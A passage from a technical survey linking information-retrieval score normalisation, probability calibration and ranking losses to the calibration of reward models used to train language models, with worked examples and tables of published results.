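Averaging these probabilities over two engines gave results about 6% better than the stronger engine alone. CombMNZ with min-max scores did about 1% better than averaging, but that difference wasn't significant.

Unlike a z-score, a probability has a meaning outside its own list. A list with nothing relevant in it could in principle get low probabilities throughout, so this method could preserve real differences between queries. In practice, the fit is weakest for such lists. Manmatha and colleagues usually needed more than 60 relevant documents before the normal curve fitted well. The normal density also falls faster than the exponential one, so the formula can make the highest-scoring documents look less likely to be relevant than those below them. Where this happened, Manmatha and colleagues replaced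 that part of the curve with a straight line ending at a probability of 1 for the highest score. The top document in those cases was therefore treated as certainly relevant, whatever the list contained.

### Merging collections that share no documents

Federated search over separate collections is the closest match to pooling responses to many prompts, because its result lists contain different items and can differ in quality. Arampatzis and Kamps (2009), in *A Signal-to-Noise Approach to Score Normalization*, split two sets of TREC documents, TREC-123 and TREC-4, into 100 collections each and searched them with three scoring functions in rotation. In TREC-123 the relevant documents were scattered over all the collections, while in TREC-4 a few collections held most of them because each collection covered a topic.

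Min-max normalisation fails badly at merging results from 100 collections because it gives the top document in each collection a score of 1. These 100 documents therefore take the first 100 places in the merged list, in arbitrary order. On average, the share of relevant documents among the first five equals the share of collections whose top document is relevant.

| Method | Share relevant in first five, TREC-123 | Share relevant in first five, TREC-4 |
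|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Z-score over each list's top 1,000 | 0.218 | 0.148 |
| Percentile among the engine's past scores | 0.248 | 0.228 |
| The same percentile, weighted by estimated signal | 0.320 | 0.272 |

Z-scores do better because a document that scores far above the rest of a long list keeps a high value. The percentile method replaces each score with the share of the engine's scores on 50 earlier queries that were no higher. Because this method compares scores with those from other queries, an engine with nothing relevant to the current query can get low values for all its documents. The percentile method's lead over z-scores is much larger on TREC-4, where the collections differ in what they hold. The last method in the table multiplies the percentile by an estimate of how much of the score is signal. Arampatzis and Kamps obtained this estimate by sending each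 engine artificial queries, some resembling human language and some made of noise.

They also tested the mixture of normal and exponential curves. It reached 0.170 on TREC-123, below even min-max, and 0.084 on TREC-4. One reason was that some collections had few or no relevant documents, so the normal curve fitted something else.

Other methods put the difference between collections back explicitly. CORI, a long-used merging formula, first estimates how well each collection suits the query. It scales this estimate to a value $C'$ between 0 and 1, scales the document's score to a value $D'$ in a similar way, and ranks by

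$$\frac{D'+0.4\,D'C'}{1.4}.$$

A document with $D'=1$ scores 1 if it comes from the most suitable kind of collection and 0.71 if it comes from the least suitable. Arampatzis and Kamps used the same estimates to choose the ten most promising collections for each query. Searching only those raised the percentile method's result from 0.250 to 0.328 on TREC-123 and from 0.228 to 0.284 on TREC-4.

A method called semi-supervised learning (SSL) instead keeps a central index of documents sampled from every collection. When a collection returns some of these documents, each has both the collection's own score and a central score. Three or more such pairs are enough to fit a line that converts the collection's scores into central scores. Collections with better documents keep their higher scores, because all documents are scored on the same central scale. For a reward model, the equivalent would be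 a few responses to each prompt, rated on a scale common to all prompts.

The percentile method does not help a developer with a single reward model. It applies the same increasing function to all of an engine's scores, which helps when engines differ but does not change the order of one engine's scores.

### Applying the transforms to reward scores

A developer can instead normalise rewards separately for each prompt. The simplest version takes several responses to the prompt and subtracts their mean reward from each response's reward. Dividing the result by the standard deviation of those rewards gives z-scores, which GRPO computes within each group of responses to the same prompt.

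Another version replaces a reward with its percentile among responses from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$u(x,y)=P_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big].$$

InfAlign and quantile reward policy optimisation, two methods of training language models, build on converting a response's reward score to its percentile among the reference model's responses to the same prompt. A value of 0.9 means that the response scores at least as high as 90% of those responses. Applying an increasing function to all of a prompt's scores leaves the percentiles unchanged, so they remove the effects of offsets, units and nonlinear distortions of the scale.

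It also simplifies KL-regularised training. If rewards have no ties, the percentiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. The normaliser from the closed-form solution becomes

$$Z(x)=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big),$$

which no longer depends on $x$. The optimal policy also moves equally far from the reference model on every prompt, including prompts where the responses hardly differ in quality.

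The percentile has to be estimated from samples. With 32 reference responses, the standard error is about 0.09 when the true value is 0.5. Every response that beats all 32 gets a value of 1, so the estimate no longer distinguishes between responses once a model has improved well beyond its reference.

### An example of what the transforms delete

Suppose a perfect reward model, whose scores equal the true quality of the responses, scores three responses to each of two prompts.

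| Prompt | Score and true quality | Minus the prompt's mean | Z-score | Rank within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 1 |
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 0.7 | −0.1 | −1.22 | 3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.22 | 3 |

Any of the transforms gives the two prompts the same set of scores. A developer who keeps responses with a z-score above 1 therefore keeps the response of quality 0.3 and discards the one of quality 0.8. Selecting the best three of the six responses by raw score gives an average quality of 0.8. Selecting by z-score keeps the top response to each prompt and leaves the two middle ones tied for third place, so the expected average falls to 0.57 if the tie is broken at random.

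Suppose the reward model wrongly adds 1 to every score for prompt B. Selecting by raw score then picks all three responses to B, whose average quality is 0.2. The z-scores don't change, so selecting by them picks the same responses as before, with an average quality of 0.57. Normalising removes a prompt's offset whether it is an error or reflects a real difference in quality, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

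### Learning the offset during training

A model can also learn to predict the offset from the prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues proposed this in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), after noticing that trained language models drifted towards one format whatever the prompt requested. They explain that a reward model reads the prompt and response together, so it may attach the free offset to the typical format of the responses as well as to the prompt. Suppose training leaves a large offset on academic papers and a small one on short briefs. This does no harm while every training pair compares two papers or two briefs. During reinforcement learning, however, the language model may answer a request for a brief with a paper. If the offset stays with the format, the paper outscores a proper brief.

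An offset that was harmless in the preference data can distort the ranking of responses to a single prompt when the data didn't cover some of those responses. The offset then depends on the response as well as the prompt, so it may not cancel when the responses' scores are compared.

The method adds a small linear layer that predicts an offset $C(x)$ from the network's state at the end of the prompt. Training adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

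$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_w)-C(x)\big)^2+\big(r(x,y_l)-C(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

with $\eta=0.05$ in the main experiments. Reinforcement learning then uses $r(x,y)-C(x)$ as the reward.

Subtracting $C(x)$ can't correct the preference for papers over briefs, because it subtracts the same number from both. Any change in their order must come from the penalty's effect on $r$ during training. If the added layer can match the average score of a pair, the squares add up to $\tfrac12\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)^2$, which no longer depends on the offset and penalises large score gaps. With $\eta=0.05$, the combined loss for a pair is lowest at a gap of about 2.1, even if every annotator prefers the same response. The predicted win probability is then 89% instead of nearly 100%, so the method loses some pairwise calibration.

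Wang and colleagues got mixed results when they trained reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and used them to tune the same model. In one example, the prompt asked for an advertisement about healthy eating. The ordinary reward model ranked a technical article first, while the new one ranked the advertisement first. The tuned language model's score rose from 29.5 to 31.6 on DROP, a reading test, and from 36.6 to 38.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. It stayed at 43.8 on the knowledge test MMLU and fell from 3.09 to 2.98 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two responses fell from 89.7% to 74.0% on chat but rose from 52.2% to 55.4% on reasoning. A version that also corrected for length brought chat accuracy back to 88.2% and raised MT-Bench to 3.67, but that version changed too many things at once for the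 gains to be credited to the offset.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the average reward should be similar for all categories of prompt once the bias is gone. Subtracting each prompt's mean relies on the same assumption, and the example with prompts A and B shows what happens when it is false.

### When the loss is acceptable

Normalising by prompt does no harm when scores are only used to rank responses to the same prompt, because those rankings don't depend on the differences between prompts that it removes. It also suits a developer who wants a fixed number of training examples from every prompt, or who wants to know how much better a response is than what a reference model usually writes. It is wrong for deciding when to refuse or defer, because even when all the responses to a prompt are bad, one will still be the best of its group.

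Pooled selection lies in between, and a simple model shows when normalising helps. Let a response's quality be $\mu(x)+\delta(x,y)$, where $\mu(x)$ is the average quality for the prompt, and let its score be $\mu(x)+c(x)+\delta(x,y)$, where $c(x)$ is the erroneous offset. Suppose that $\mu$ and $c$ are uncorrelated and average zero over prompts, with variances $V_\mu$ and $V_c$. Raw scores have a mean squared error of $V_c$. Subtracting each prompt's mean score removes $\mu$ along with $c$ and leaves an error of $V_\mu$. Normalising therefore helps if the false differences between prompts are larger than the real ones.

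Keeping part of the prompt's mean does better than either extreme. If a developer keeps a fraction $w$ of it, the error is $(1-w)^2V_\mu+w^2V_c$, which is smallest at

$$w=\frac{V_\mu}{V_\mu+V_c}.$$

When $V_\mu=1$ and $V_c=3$, the error is 3 for raw scores, 1 for fully centred scores, and 0.75 for scores that keep a quarter of the mean. If human ratings hardly vary between prompts, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated for HelpSteer2, $w$ is close to zero and full centring is right. In the original HelpSteer, about a quarter of the variance in ratings lay between prompts, so some of the mean is worth keeping. The scores alone determine only the sum $V_\mu+V_c$, so choosing $w$ requires some labels on single responses.

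## Fitting a map from scores to probabilities, and measuring the result

A developer can also use labels on single responses to fit a function that turns a score into the expected label, such as the probability that a person would find the response acceptable. Fitting this function doesn't change the reward model. The labels should come from examples the reward model did not train on, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data. Search researchers were already fitting such functions in the early 1990s.

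### Why search needed probabilities

The probability ranking principle states that a search system serves its user best by listing documents in order of their probability of relevance, estimated from all available evidence. *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) justified the principle under certain assumptions and showed that it can fail without them. The main difficulty is that the principle treats each document separately, although a second copy of an article is worth little to someone who has read the first.

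The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* adds that the proof covers only one query at a time. Its own scoring formula shows why this matters. Let $x_i=1$ if a document contains index term $i$ and $x_i=0$ otherwise. If terms occur independently of each other, the score is

$$g(x)=\sum_i c_i x_i + C,\qquad c_i=\log\frac{p_i(1-q_i)}{q_i(1-p_i)},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that a relevant and an irrelevant document contain the term. Apart from a term for the costs of errors, $g(x)$ is the log-odds that the document is relevant. The constant $C$ includes the prior odds of relevance, so it varies from query to query but is the same for every document. A system that only sorts can leave it out, and its scores then lack exactly the query offset that would make them comparable.

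A system that has to accept or reject each document needs more than a ranking. In the filtering track of the TREC evaluations, systems decided whether each news story matched users' standing interests, called profiles, as it arrived. *The TREC 2002 Filtering Track Report* (Robertson and Soboroff, 2002) describes a scoring rule that gave two points for each relevant story accepted and subtracted one for each irrelevant story accepted. Accepting a story with probability $p$ of relevance earns $2p-(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive when $p$ exceeds one third. The same cut-off is therefore right for every profile, as long as the system's estimates of $p$ are accurate.

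### Staged logistic regression, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Cooper, Gey and Dabney proposed a way to estimate such probabilities in *Probabilistic Retrieval Based on Staged Logistic Regression* (1992). Cooper, Gey and Chen, in *Probabilistic Retrieval in the TIPSTER Collections*, applied it at the first TREC. A first regression used six frequency statistics to estimate how much one word stem shared by the query and document raises the log-odds of relevance. They added up these contributions over all shared stems to get a total, $Z$. This total tends to be too high, because the stems overlap in meaning and long documents match more stems by chance. A second regression therefore estimated the log-odds as

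$$\text{constant}+3.63\log\max(Z,1)-1.45\log L,$$

where $L$ is the document's length. At the same $Z$, doubling the length lowers the log-odds by about 1.

Cooper, Gey and Chen wanted to show users these probabilities to help them decide whether to keep reading down the list. They report that they failed to do this at TREC because the method needs relevance judgements from a random sample, or from one with some other known structure, and as far as they could find out, the TREC judgements came from neither. A developer who calibrates a reward model on responses that someone hand-picked for labelling has the same problem.

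Platt scaling starts from a finished score $s$ and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in

$$p=\sigma(as+b).$$

The usual criterion is log loss, which for labels $y_j$ of 0 or 1 and predictions $p_j$ is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\big[y_j\log p_j+(1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\big].$$

A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum if the label is 1 and 2.30 if it is 0. The expected loss is lowest when every prediction equals the true probability. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same formula applied to pairs, with the score difference in place of $as+b$.

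Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function of the score with the smallest squared error, without assuming a logistic shape. If four responses, in increasing order of score, have labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, because averaging the middle two labels removes the reversal. This flexibility requires more labels and creates ties, whereas Platt scaling with a positive $a$ preserves the order of all scores exactly.

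### What a single map cannot correct

Suppose a reward model gives only two scores, and people label many responses to each of two prompts as acceptable or not. Each row of the table covers the same number of responses.

| Prompt | Score | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 50% |
| A | 0 | 10% |
| B | 2.2 | 90% |
| B | 0 | 50% |

On prompt B, the logistic function of the score equals the share of acceptable responses. On prompt A, every score is 2.2 too high. Platt scaling on all the data gives $a=0.77$ and $b=-0.85$, which turns the two scores into probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Isotonic regression gives the same probabilities. No function of the score alone can do better, because it must assign the same probability to equal scores on both prompts. These probabilities are 0.2 too high for every response to A and 0.2 too low for every response to B. A filter that keeps responses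 with a probability above 0.6 keeps the better responses to A and discards the worse responses to B, although these two groups are equally good.

The most common measure of calibration does not detect this failure. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$, often ten of equal width, and compares the average prediction with the average label in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^M\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\Big|\,\overline{p}_m-\overline{y}_m\Big|.$$

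Of all responses with a predicted probability of 0.7, 70% are acceptable, so the pooled error is zero. The errors on A and B cancel within each bin. Computing ECE separately for each prompt and then averaging prevents this cancellation.

| Predicted probability | Pooled ECE | ECE averaged over prompts | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic function of the raw score (0.9 or 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.729 |
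| 0.5 for everything | 0 | 0.2 | 0.693 |
| Platt scaling (0.7 or 0.3) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.611 |
| Each prompt's average (0.3 for A, 0.7 for B) | 0 | 0 | 0.611 |
| True share for each prompt and score | 0 | 0 | 0.509 |

Predicting 0.5 for every response gives a perfect pooled ECE because half of all the responses are acceptable. Similarly, an advertising system could look well calibrated by predicting the overall click rate for every advertisement. Computing ECE within each prompt and then averaging detects this constant prediction, but it misses predictions that are constant within each prompt, which are just as useless for best-of-n. Log loss is better here because it also rewards predictions that separate good responses from bad ones. Its value is hard to interpret alone, since even the true probabilities have a loss of 0.509, and on real data nobody knows this minimum.

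Averaging over prompts also needs many labels for each prompt. If ten responses each have an even chance of being acceptable, the observed share differs from 50% by 12 percentage points on average, so even perfect predictions would appear to be off by that much. A developer with few labels per prompt can instead compute the error for groups of prompts, such as coding prompts or long prompts, but offsets that differ within a group can still cancel.

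### Adding information about the query

A map can give equal scores different probabilities if it also takes information about the query as input. In the example, $\sigma(s+b_x)$ gives the correct probability for both prompts when $b_A=-2.2$ and $b_B=0$.

Robertson (2002), in *Threshold setting and performance optimization in adaptive filtering*, used a map of this type for TREC filtering:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta+\gamma\,\frac{s}{s_{1\%}},$$

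where $s_{1\%}$ is the average score of the top 1% of documents retrieved for the profile. Dividing by $s_{1\%}$ removes differences in unit between profiles, though not differences in zero. Robertson took starting values for $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from older TREC data and then adjusted $\beta$ for each profile as relevance judgements came in. The slope $\gamma$ stayed fixed, because judgements existed only for high-scoring documents and therefore gave little evidence about it.

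Robertson added imaginary documents to the data that pull $\beta$ towards its starting value, so that a few judgements don't move it too far. Suppose a developer does the same for prompt A, starting from the raw scores, and labels five responses at each score. The predictions add up to seven acceptable responses, but only three are acceptable. The fit lowers the offset by the full 2.2 without imaginary responses, but by only 1.0 with ten of them. With those ten, it would take about a hundred labels to lower the offset by 2.0.

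A filtering profile can stay in use for months, so judgements accumulate. Most prompts to a language model arrive only once, so a developer has to predict their offsets from other information. Search researchers have studied a related task, query performance prediction, which estimates how well a system has answered a query without any relevance labels for it. *Not All Relevance Scores are Equal* (Cohen, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) lists several approaches, including measuring the spread of the scores, comparing several rankings of the same documents, and adding noise to the documents to see whether the ranking changes. It also notes that established predictors work less well for neural rankers.

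Such predictors can be inputs to a calibration map. For reward models, the simplest is the mean score $m(x)$ of several responses to the prompt:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a\big(s-m(x)\big)+w\,m(x)+b.$$

In a linear regression of quality on the score, the fitted $w$ is the fraction of the mean that minimised the error when normalising by prompt. The scores alone could not determine this fraction. The labels must cover many prompts, because 10,000 labels on 20 prompts provide only 20 examples of an offset. The mean doesn't always help. For example, prompts A and B have identical scores, so only labels or information from the prompts' text could distinguish them.

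Experiments on advertising data show how much extra inputs can matter. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared maps on Avazu, a dataset of about 40 million records of whether users clicked on ads. Besides pooled ECE, it reported the gap between predicted and actual clicks on each website, relative to the actual clicks. The website here corresponds to the query in search.

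| Map | Pooled ECE | Error by website |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0413 | 0.4207 |
| Platt scaling | 0.0109 | 0.2294 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0088 | 0.2313 |
| Neural network, score only | 0.0080 | 0.2119 |
| Neural network, score and other features | 0.0033 | 0.1172 |

The outputs of both neural networks can only increase with the score when the other features are fixed. Replacing Platt scaling with a far more flexible function of the score barely reduced the error measured by website, while adding features nearly halved it. On a second dataset, from the shopping site Taobao, the full method improved on Platt scaling by only about 7%. Bai, Zhang and colleagues fitted their Avazu maps to about eight million records, which are easy to collect from clicks but not from human raters.

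### Calibrating neural rankers

Neural rankers process the text of the query and document directly. They have many more parameters than earlier rankers, and text collections with graded labels often cover fewer than 100 queries.

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues noted that neural relevance scores are not calibrated across queries, so they measured calibration only within queries. For pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant document, they compared the predicted probability of the right order with how often the ranker got it right. To improve the predictions, they scored each document 150 times while randomly switching off parts of the network's last layers. This reduced the error of a small BERT model from 0.703 to 0.465 on TREC 2019 queries, and from 0.493 to 0.396 on an older news collection. Another ranker's error on the news collection rose slightly, from 0.256 to 0.264. Because the measure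 excludes comparisons between queries, these gains are not evidence that the method reduces query offsets.

In *Explain then Rank*, Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2024) aimed for scores that match relevance grades. They asked the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to explain whether a document was relevant to a query, then trained a BERT ranker to predict the grade from the explanation alone. In one version, Llama 2 gave a verdict with reasons, and they combined up to 20 samples, keeping only the new sentences from each. In the other, Llama 2 generated arguments both for and against the document's relevance.

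They trained on 97 TREC queries and tested on 67 others, with grades from 0 to 3.

| Method | NDCG | ECE | Class-balanced ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ranker, uncalibrated | 0.799 | 0.320 | 1.205 |
| The same ranker with Platt scaling | 0.799 | 0.125 | 1.141 |
| BERT trained on the query and document | 0.738 | 0.266 | 1.253 |
| BERT trained on verdicts with reasons | 0.815 | 0.067 | 0.996 |
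| BERT trained on arguments for and against | 0.822 | 0.428 | 0.862 |

The three BERT rankers had the same starting weights, labels and training loss, so the explanations account for the differences between them. Changing the loss had a smaller effect than adding explanations.

The last method has the worst ordinary ECE but the best class-balanced ECE, which is the average of the errors computed separately for the documents of each true grade. Yu and colleagues prefer the class-balanced measure because 58% of the documents have the lowest grade, so a ranker can get a low ordinary ECE by keeping its predictions near that grade.

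But this measure also penalises correct probabilities when the outcome is uncertain. In the example with prompts A and B, the true probabilities have a class-balanced error of 0.34, because an acceptable response with a probability of 0.5 counts as an error of 0.5. Replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.1 with 0 would reduce the error to 0.30 but make the predictions overconfident. The class-balanced results therefore show that the explanations helped to separate the grades, but they are weaker evidence about calibration.

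Yu and colleagues also tested whether the new scores were more useful for query performance prediction. Weighted information gain, a predictor based on how high the top scores are, had a correlation with actual performance of 0.18 for the uncalibrated ranker, 0.20 after Platt scaling, 0.27 with arguments for and against, and only 0.06 with verdicts and reasons, the method with the lowest ECE. A correlation from 67 queries has a standard error of about 0.12, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

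### Pairwise calibration of reward models

*InfAlign* (2024) shows in a small example that score distributions vary between prompts. It uses a reward model trained on preferences for helpful responses to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, then plots the scores against their ranks. If the scores matched percentiles, all the points would lie on one straight line. For most prompts the points are off that line, by amounts that vary between prompts, so one shared map could not turn the scores into percentiles for every prompt. Matching percentiles is a different standard from scale calibration, because percentiles do not reflect differences in quality between prompts.

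Preference data are enough to test pairwise calibration. In this test, ECE compares the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response wins with how often it wins. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran the test in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, using an OpenAssistant reward model and pairs of English summaries. They then translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

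| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Pairwise ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries made the model less accurate and more overconfident. LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted or deleted random words. With a few changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. Better calibration doesn't show that the model can be trusted on garbled text, because a model that gives every pair even odds is perfectly calibrated if it is right half the time. It was also unclear whether the original preferences still applied to such text.

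The results for translated prompts look reassuring, but a pairwise test can't detect a change that affects both responses equally. LeVine and colleagues provide some evidence of such a change in a separate experiment on detecting unfamiliar inputs. They computed

$$-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}\big),$$

which falls by exactly $c$ if both scores rise by $c$. This quantity distinguished translated prompts from English ones 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Translating the prompt thus seems to have shifted the level of the scores somewhat, even though pairwise calibration did not get worse.

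In the example with prompts A and B, suppose annotators prefer the response with a score of 2.2 to the one with a score of 0 in 90% of comparisons on both prompts. The raw scores then have a pairwise ECE of zero, even though they overstate by 0.4 the probability that a response to A is acceptable. Dividing all scores by a constant fitted to new preferences can correct general overconfidence about pairs, but it does not correct this kind of error.

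### Correcting for length after training

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct a trained reward model's bias towards long responses. They assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They fit a smooth curve to the rewards of many responses as a function of length, then subtract from each reward the curve's value at that response's length. The method needs no labels or retraining, and correcting 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

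They tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.1 percentage points, from a loss of 1.0 for one model to a gain of 9.2 for another. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points.

The correction can change accuracy only by reordering responses to the same prompt, which Platt scaling with a positive slope never does. Like a fixed length penalty, the correction leaves prompt offsets in place, so it can't replace a map fitted to labels. It also relies on the assumption that true quality does not depend on length. If longer responses really are better, the correction removes some of that difference too.

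Prompt offsets can also distort the length correction, because the curve is fitted to responses to different prompts. Suppose a reward model adds two points to every response to an essay prompt, and essays are longer than other responses. The fitted curve then rises with length even if the model has no preference for the longer of two essays, so subtracting the curve wrongly penalises the longer one. Subtracting each prompt's mean from both the rewards and the lengths before fitting the curve would largely avoid this.

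## Pairwise and listwise losses

Platt scaling and isotonic regression never reverse the order of two scores, so they can't repair a reward model that ranks the responses to a prompt badly. The order depends on the training loss, and search researchers have compared several. These losses differ mainly in how strongly they correct a mistake at the top of a list compared with one further down.

### From pairs to whole lists

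Suppose a query has $n$ documents with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and relevance grades $y_1,\dots,y_n$. RankNet, published in 2005, takes every pair with different grades and adds up

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RankNet}}=\sum_{y_i>y_j}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big).$$

For one such pair, training raises $s_i$ and lowers $s_j$ with the same strength,

$$\lambda_{ij}=\sigma(s_j-s_i),$$

which is the gradient of the loss with its sign reversed. It is close to 0 when the better document leads clearly, 0.5 when the two tie, and close to 1 when the worse document leads clearly. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, compares these gradients to forces on the documents. Adding up all the forces on a document before updating the network cut RankNet's training time from nearly quadratic in the number of documents per query to nearly linear.

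RankNet gives a pair at the bottom of the list the same weight as a pair at the top, but people mostly look at the first few results. NDCG accounts for this by dividing each document's contribution by a logarithm of its position. Researchers often use NDCG@10, which counts only the first ten positions. Gradient descent can't raise NDCG directly because a tiny change in the scores usually doesn't change the order, so the derivative is zero. When two documents do change places, NDCG jumps.

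Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, avoided this problem by specifying the gradient without first writing down a loss. Their method, LambdaRank, multiplies RankNet's force by the amount that NDCG would change if the two documents swapped places:

$$\lambda_{ij}=\sigma(s_j-s_i)\,\big|\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}\big|.$$

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, introduced the listwise method ListNet, which turns both scores and grades into probabilities of coming first:

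$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ListNet}}=-\sum_i q_i\log p_i.$$

This loss is a softmax cross-entropy, and it moves each score in proportion to $q_i-p_i$. A fuller version compares the probabilities of all $n!$ orderings, which takes far too long for real lists. Many later papers replace $q_i$ with the document's share of the total grade, $y_i/\sum_j y_j$.

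ListMLE, from Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, uses the Plackett-Luce model of how a ranking arises. The model picks the first document from the whole list, the second from those that remain, and so on, each time with softmax probabilities. If the documents are numbered from best to worst, the correct ranking has probability

$$P=\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{m=k}^{n}e^{s_m}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ListMLE}}=-\log P.$$

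At each step, the correct document's score rises in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and every other remaining document's score falls in proportion to its own probability. Computation time grows linearly with the length of the list.

### One list under the four losses

Suppose a model has swapped the best two of four documents and the worst two, scoring the worse document in each pair one point above the better one. The last four columns show how strongly each loss raises or lowers each document's score.

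| Document | Grade | Score | RankNet | LambdaRank | ListNet | ListMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 3 | −0.564 | −0.090 | −0.407 | −0.488 |
| A | 3 | 2 | 1.119 | 0.156 | 0.407 | 0.763 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1.119 | −0.051 | −0.055 | −0.932 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.564 | −0.016 | 0.055 | 0.657 |

Only the proportions within a column matter, because the learning rate can offset a difference in overall size. RankNet corrects the two mistakes equally, moving A up relative to B, and C up relative to D, by 1.68 each. LambdaRank corrects the top mistake 7.0 times as strongly as the bottom one, since swapping A and B would change NDCG by 0.157, and swapping C and D by only 0.007. The ratio is 7.4 for ListNet but 0.8 for ListMLE, so a listwise loss doesn't necessarily give more weight to the top of the list. The last step of the Plackett-Luce model is an ordinary comparison between C and D, and it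 counts as much as the first.

Best-of-n returns only the top response. If these four items were responses to a prompt, only correcting the first mistake would improve the result. A model with limited capacity or data can't always correct both.

Burges gives an example in which the two goals conflict. The only relevant documents in a list are at positions 1 and 15, so 13 pairs are in the wrong order, one for each irrelevant document above the second relevant one. If the relevant documents move to positions 4 and 10, only 11 pairs are wrong. This change fits RankNet's aim of reducing pairwise errors, but the first result is now irrelevant and the sum in NDCG falls from 1.25 to 0.72. A reward model could likewise become more accurate on pairs but worse at best-of-n selection.

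A loss that gives more weight to the top of the ranking is less suitable for a reward model used in GRPO, where every response in a group affects the update. A developer who filters out poor responses may need the ranking to be accurate at the bottom more than at the top.

### Longer lists leave the offset free

Apart from rounding, each of the last four columns in the table adds up to zero, as translation invariance requires. In RankNet and LambdaRank, the two forces in each pair cancel. In ListNet, adding $c$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each softmax by $e^c$, which leaves the softmax unchanged. ListMLE uses a product of such fractions, so it is unchanged too. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes the same invariance for the Plackett-Luce model in general.

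Training on a list of forty responses to one prompt leaves the prompt offset undetermined, just as training on a pair does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is therefore wrong to list an absolute reward scale among the advantages of listwise reward models.

The choice of loss can still change the unit. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability that one response ranks above another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores, whatever else is in the list, so ListMLE keeps the unit of the Bradley-Terry model. ListNet's loss is lowest when the differences between scores equal the differences between grades. A response one grade above another then scores one point higher, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 73% chance of winning, even if every annotator prefers it. Reading such scores as Bradley-Terry scores can therefore give badly calibrated pairwise probabilities.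 Xia and colleagues object to the same property because ListNet's loss rises again when the better document's lead exceeds the target, which penalises some confident and correct rankings.

In practice, invariance can let all the scores drift together. When Yan and colleagues trained a ranker on Web30K with the softmax loss, its scores had a root mean square error of about 260 against grades that run from 0 to 4. One rescaling shared by all queries reduced the error to 0.74, the same to two decimals as for a pointwise model. Nearly all of the drift must therefore have been common to all queries, even though the loss would have permitted a different offset for each one.

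### How much listwise losses gain in search

The gain from using a softmax loss instead of a pointwise loss depends on the data. In the table below, the first two rows come from Yan and colleagues and the other three from Bai and colleagues. All figures are NDCG@10 for small neural networks.

| Dataset | Documents per query | Training labels | Pointwise | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web30K | 119 | Grades | 0.4956 | 0.5002 |
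| Istella | 316 | Grades | 0.6786 | 0.6978 |
| Web30K | 119 | Relevant or not | 0.4626 | 0.4578 |
| Yahoo | 24 | Relevant or not | 0.6852 | 0.6993 |
| Istella | 316 | Relevant or not | 0.6560 | 0.6839 |

On Web30K, the softmax loss scores less than 0.005 higher with full grades and lower by about the same amount with two-level labels. On Istella, where only 3.7% of documents have a grade above zero, it gains 0.019 with full grades and 0.028 with two-level labels. Bai and colleagues chose the best version of each pointwise model by prediction error and of each softmax model by NDCG, so the last three rows may understate how well pointwise losses can rank.

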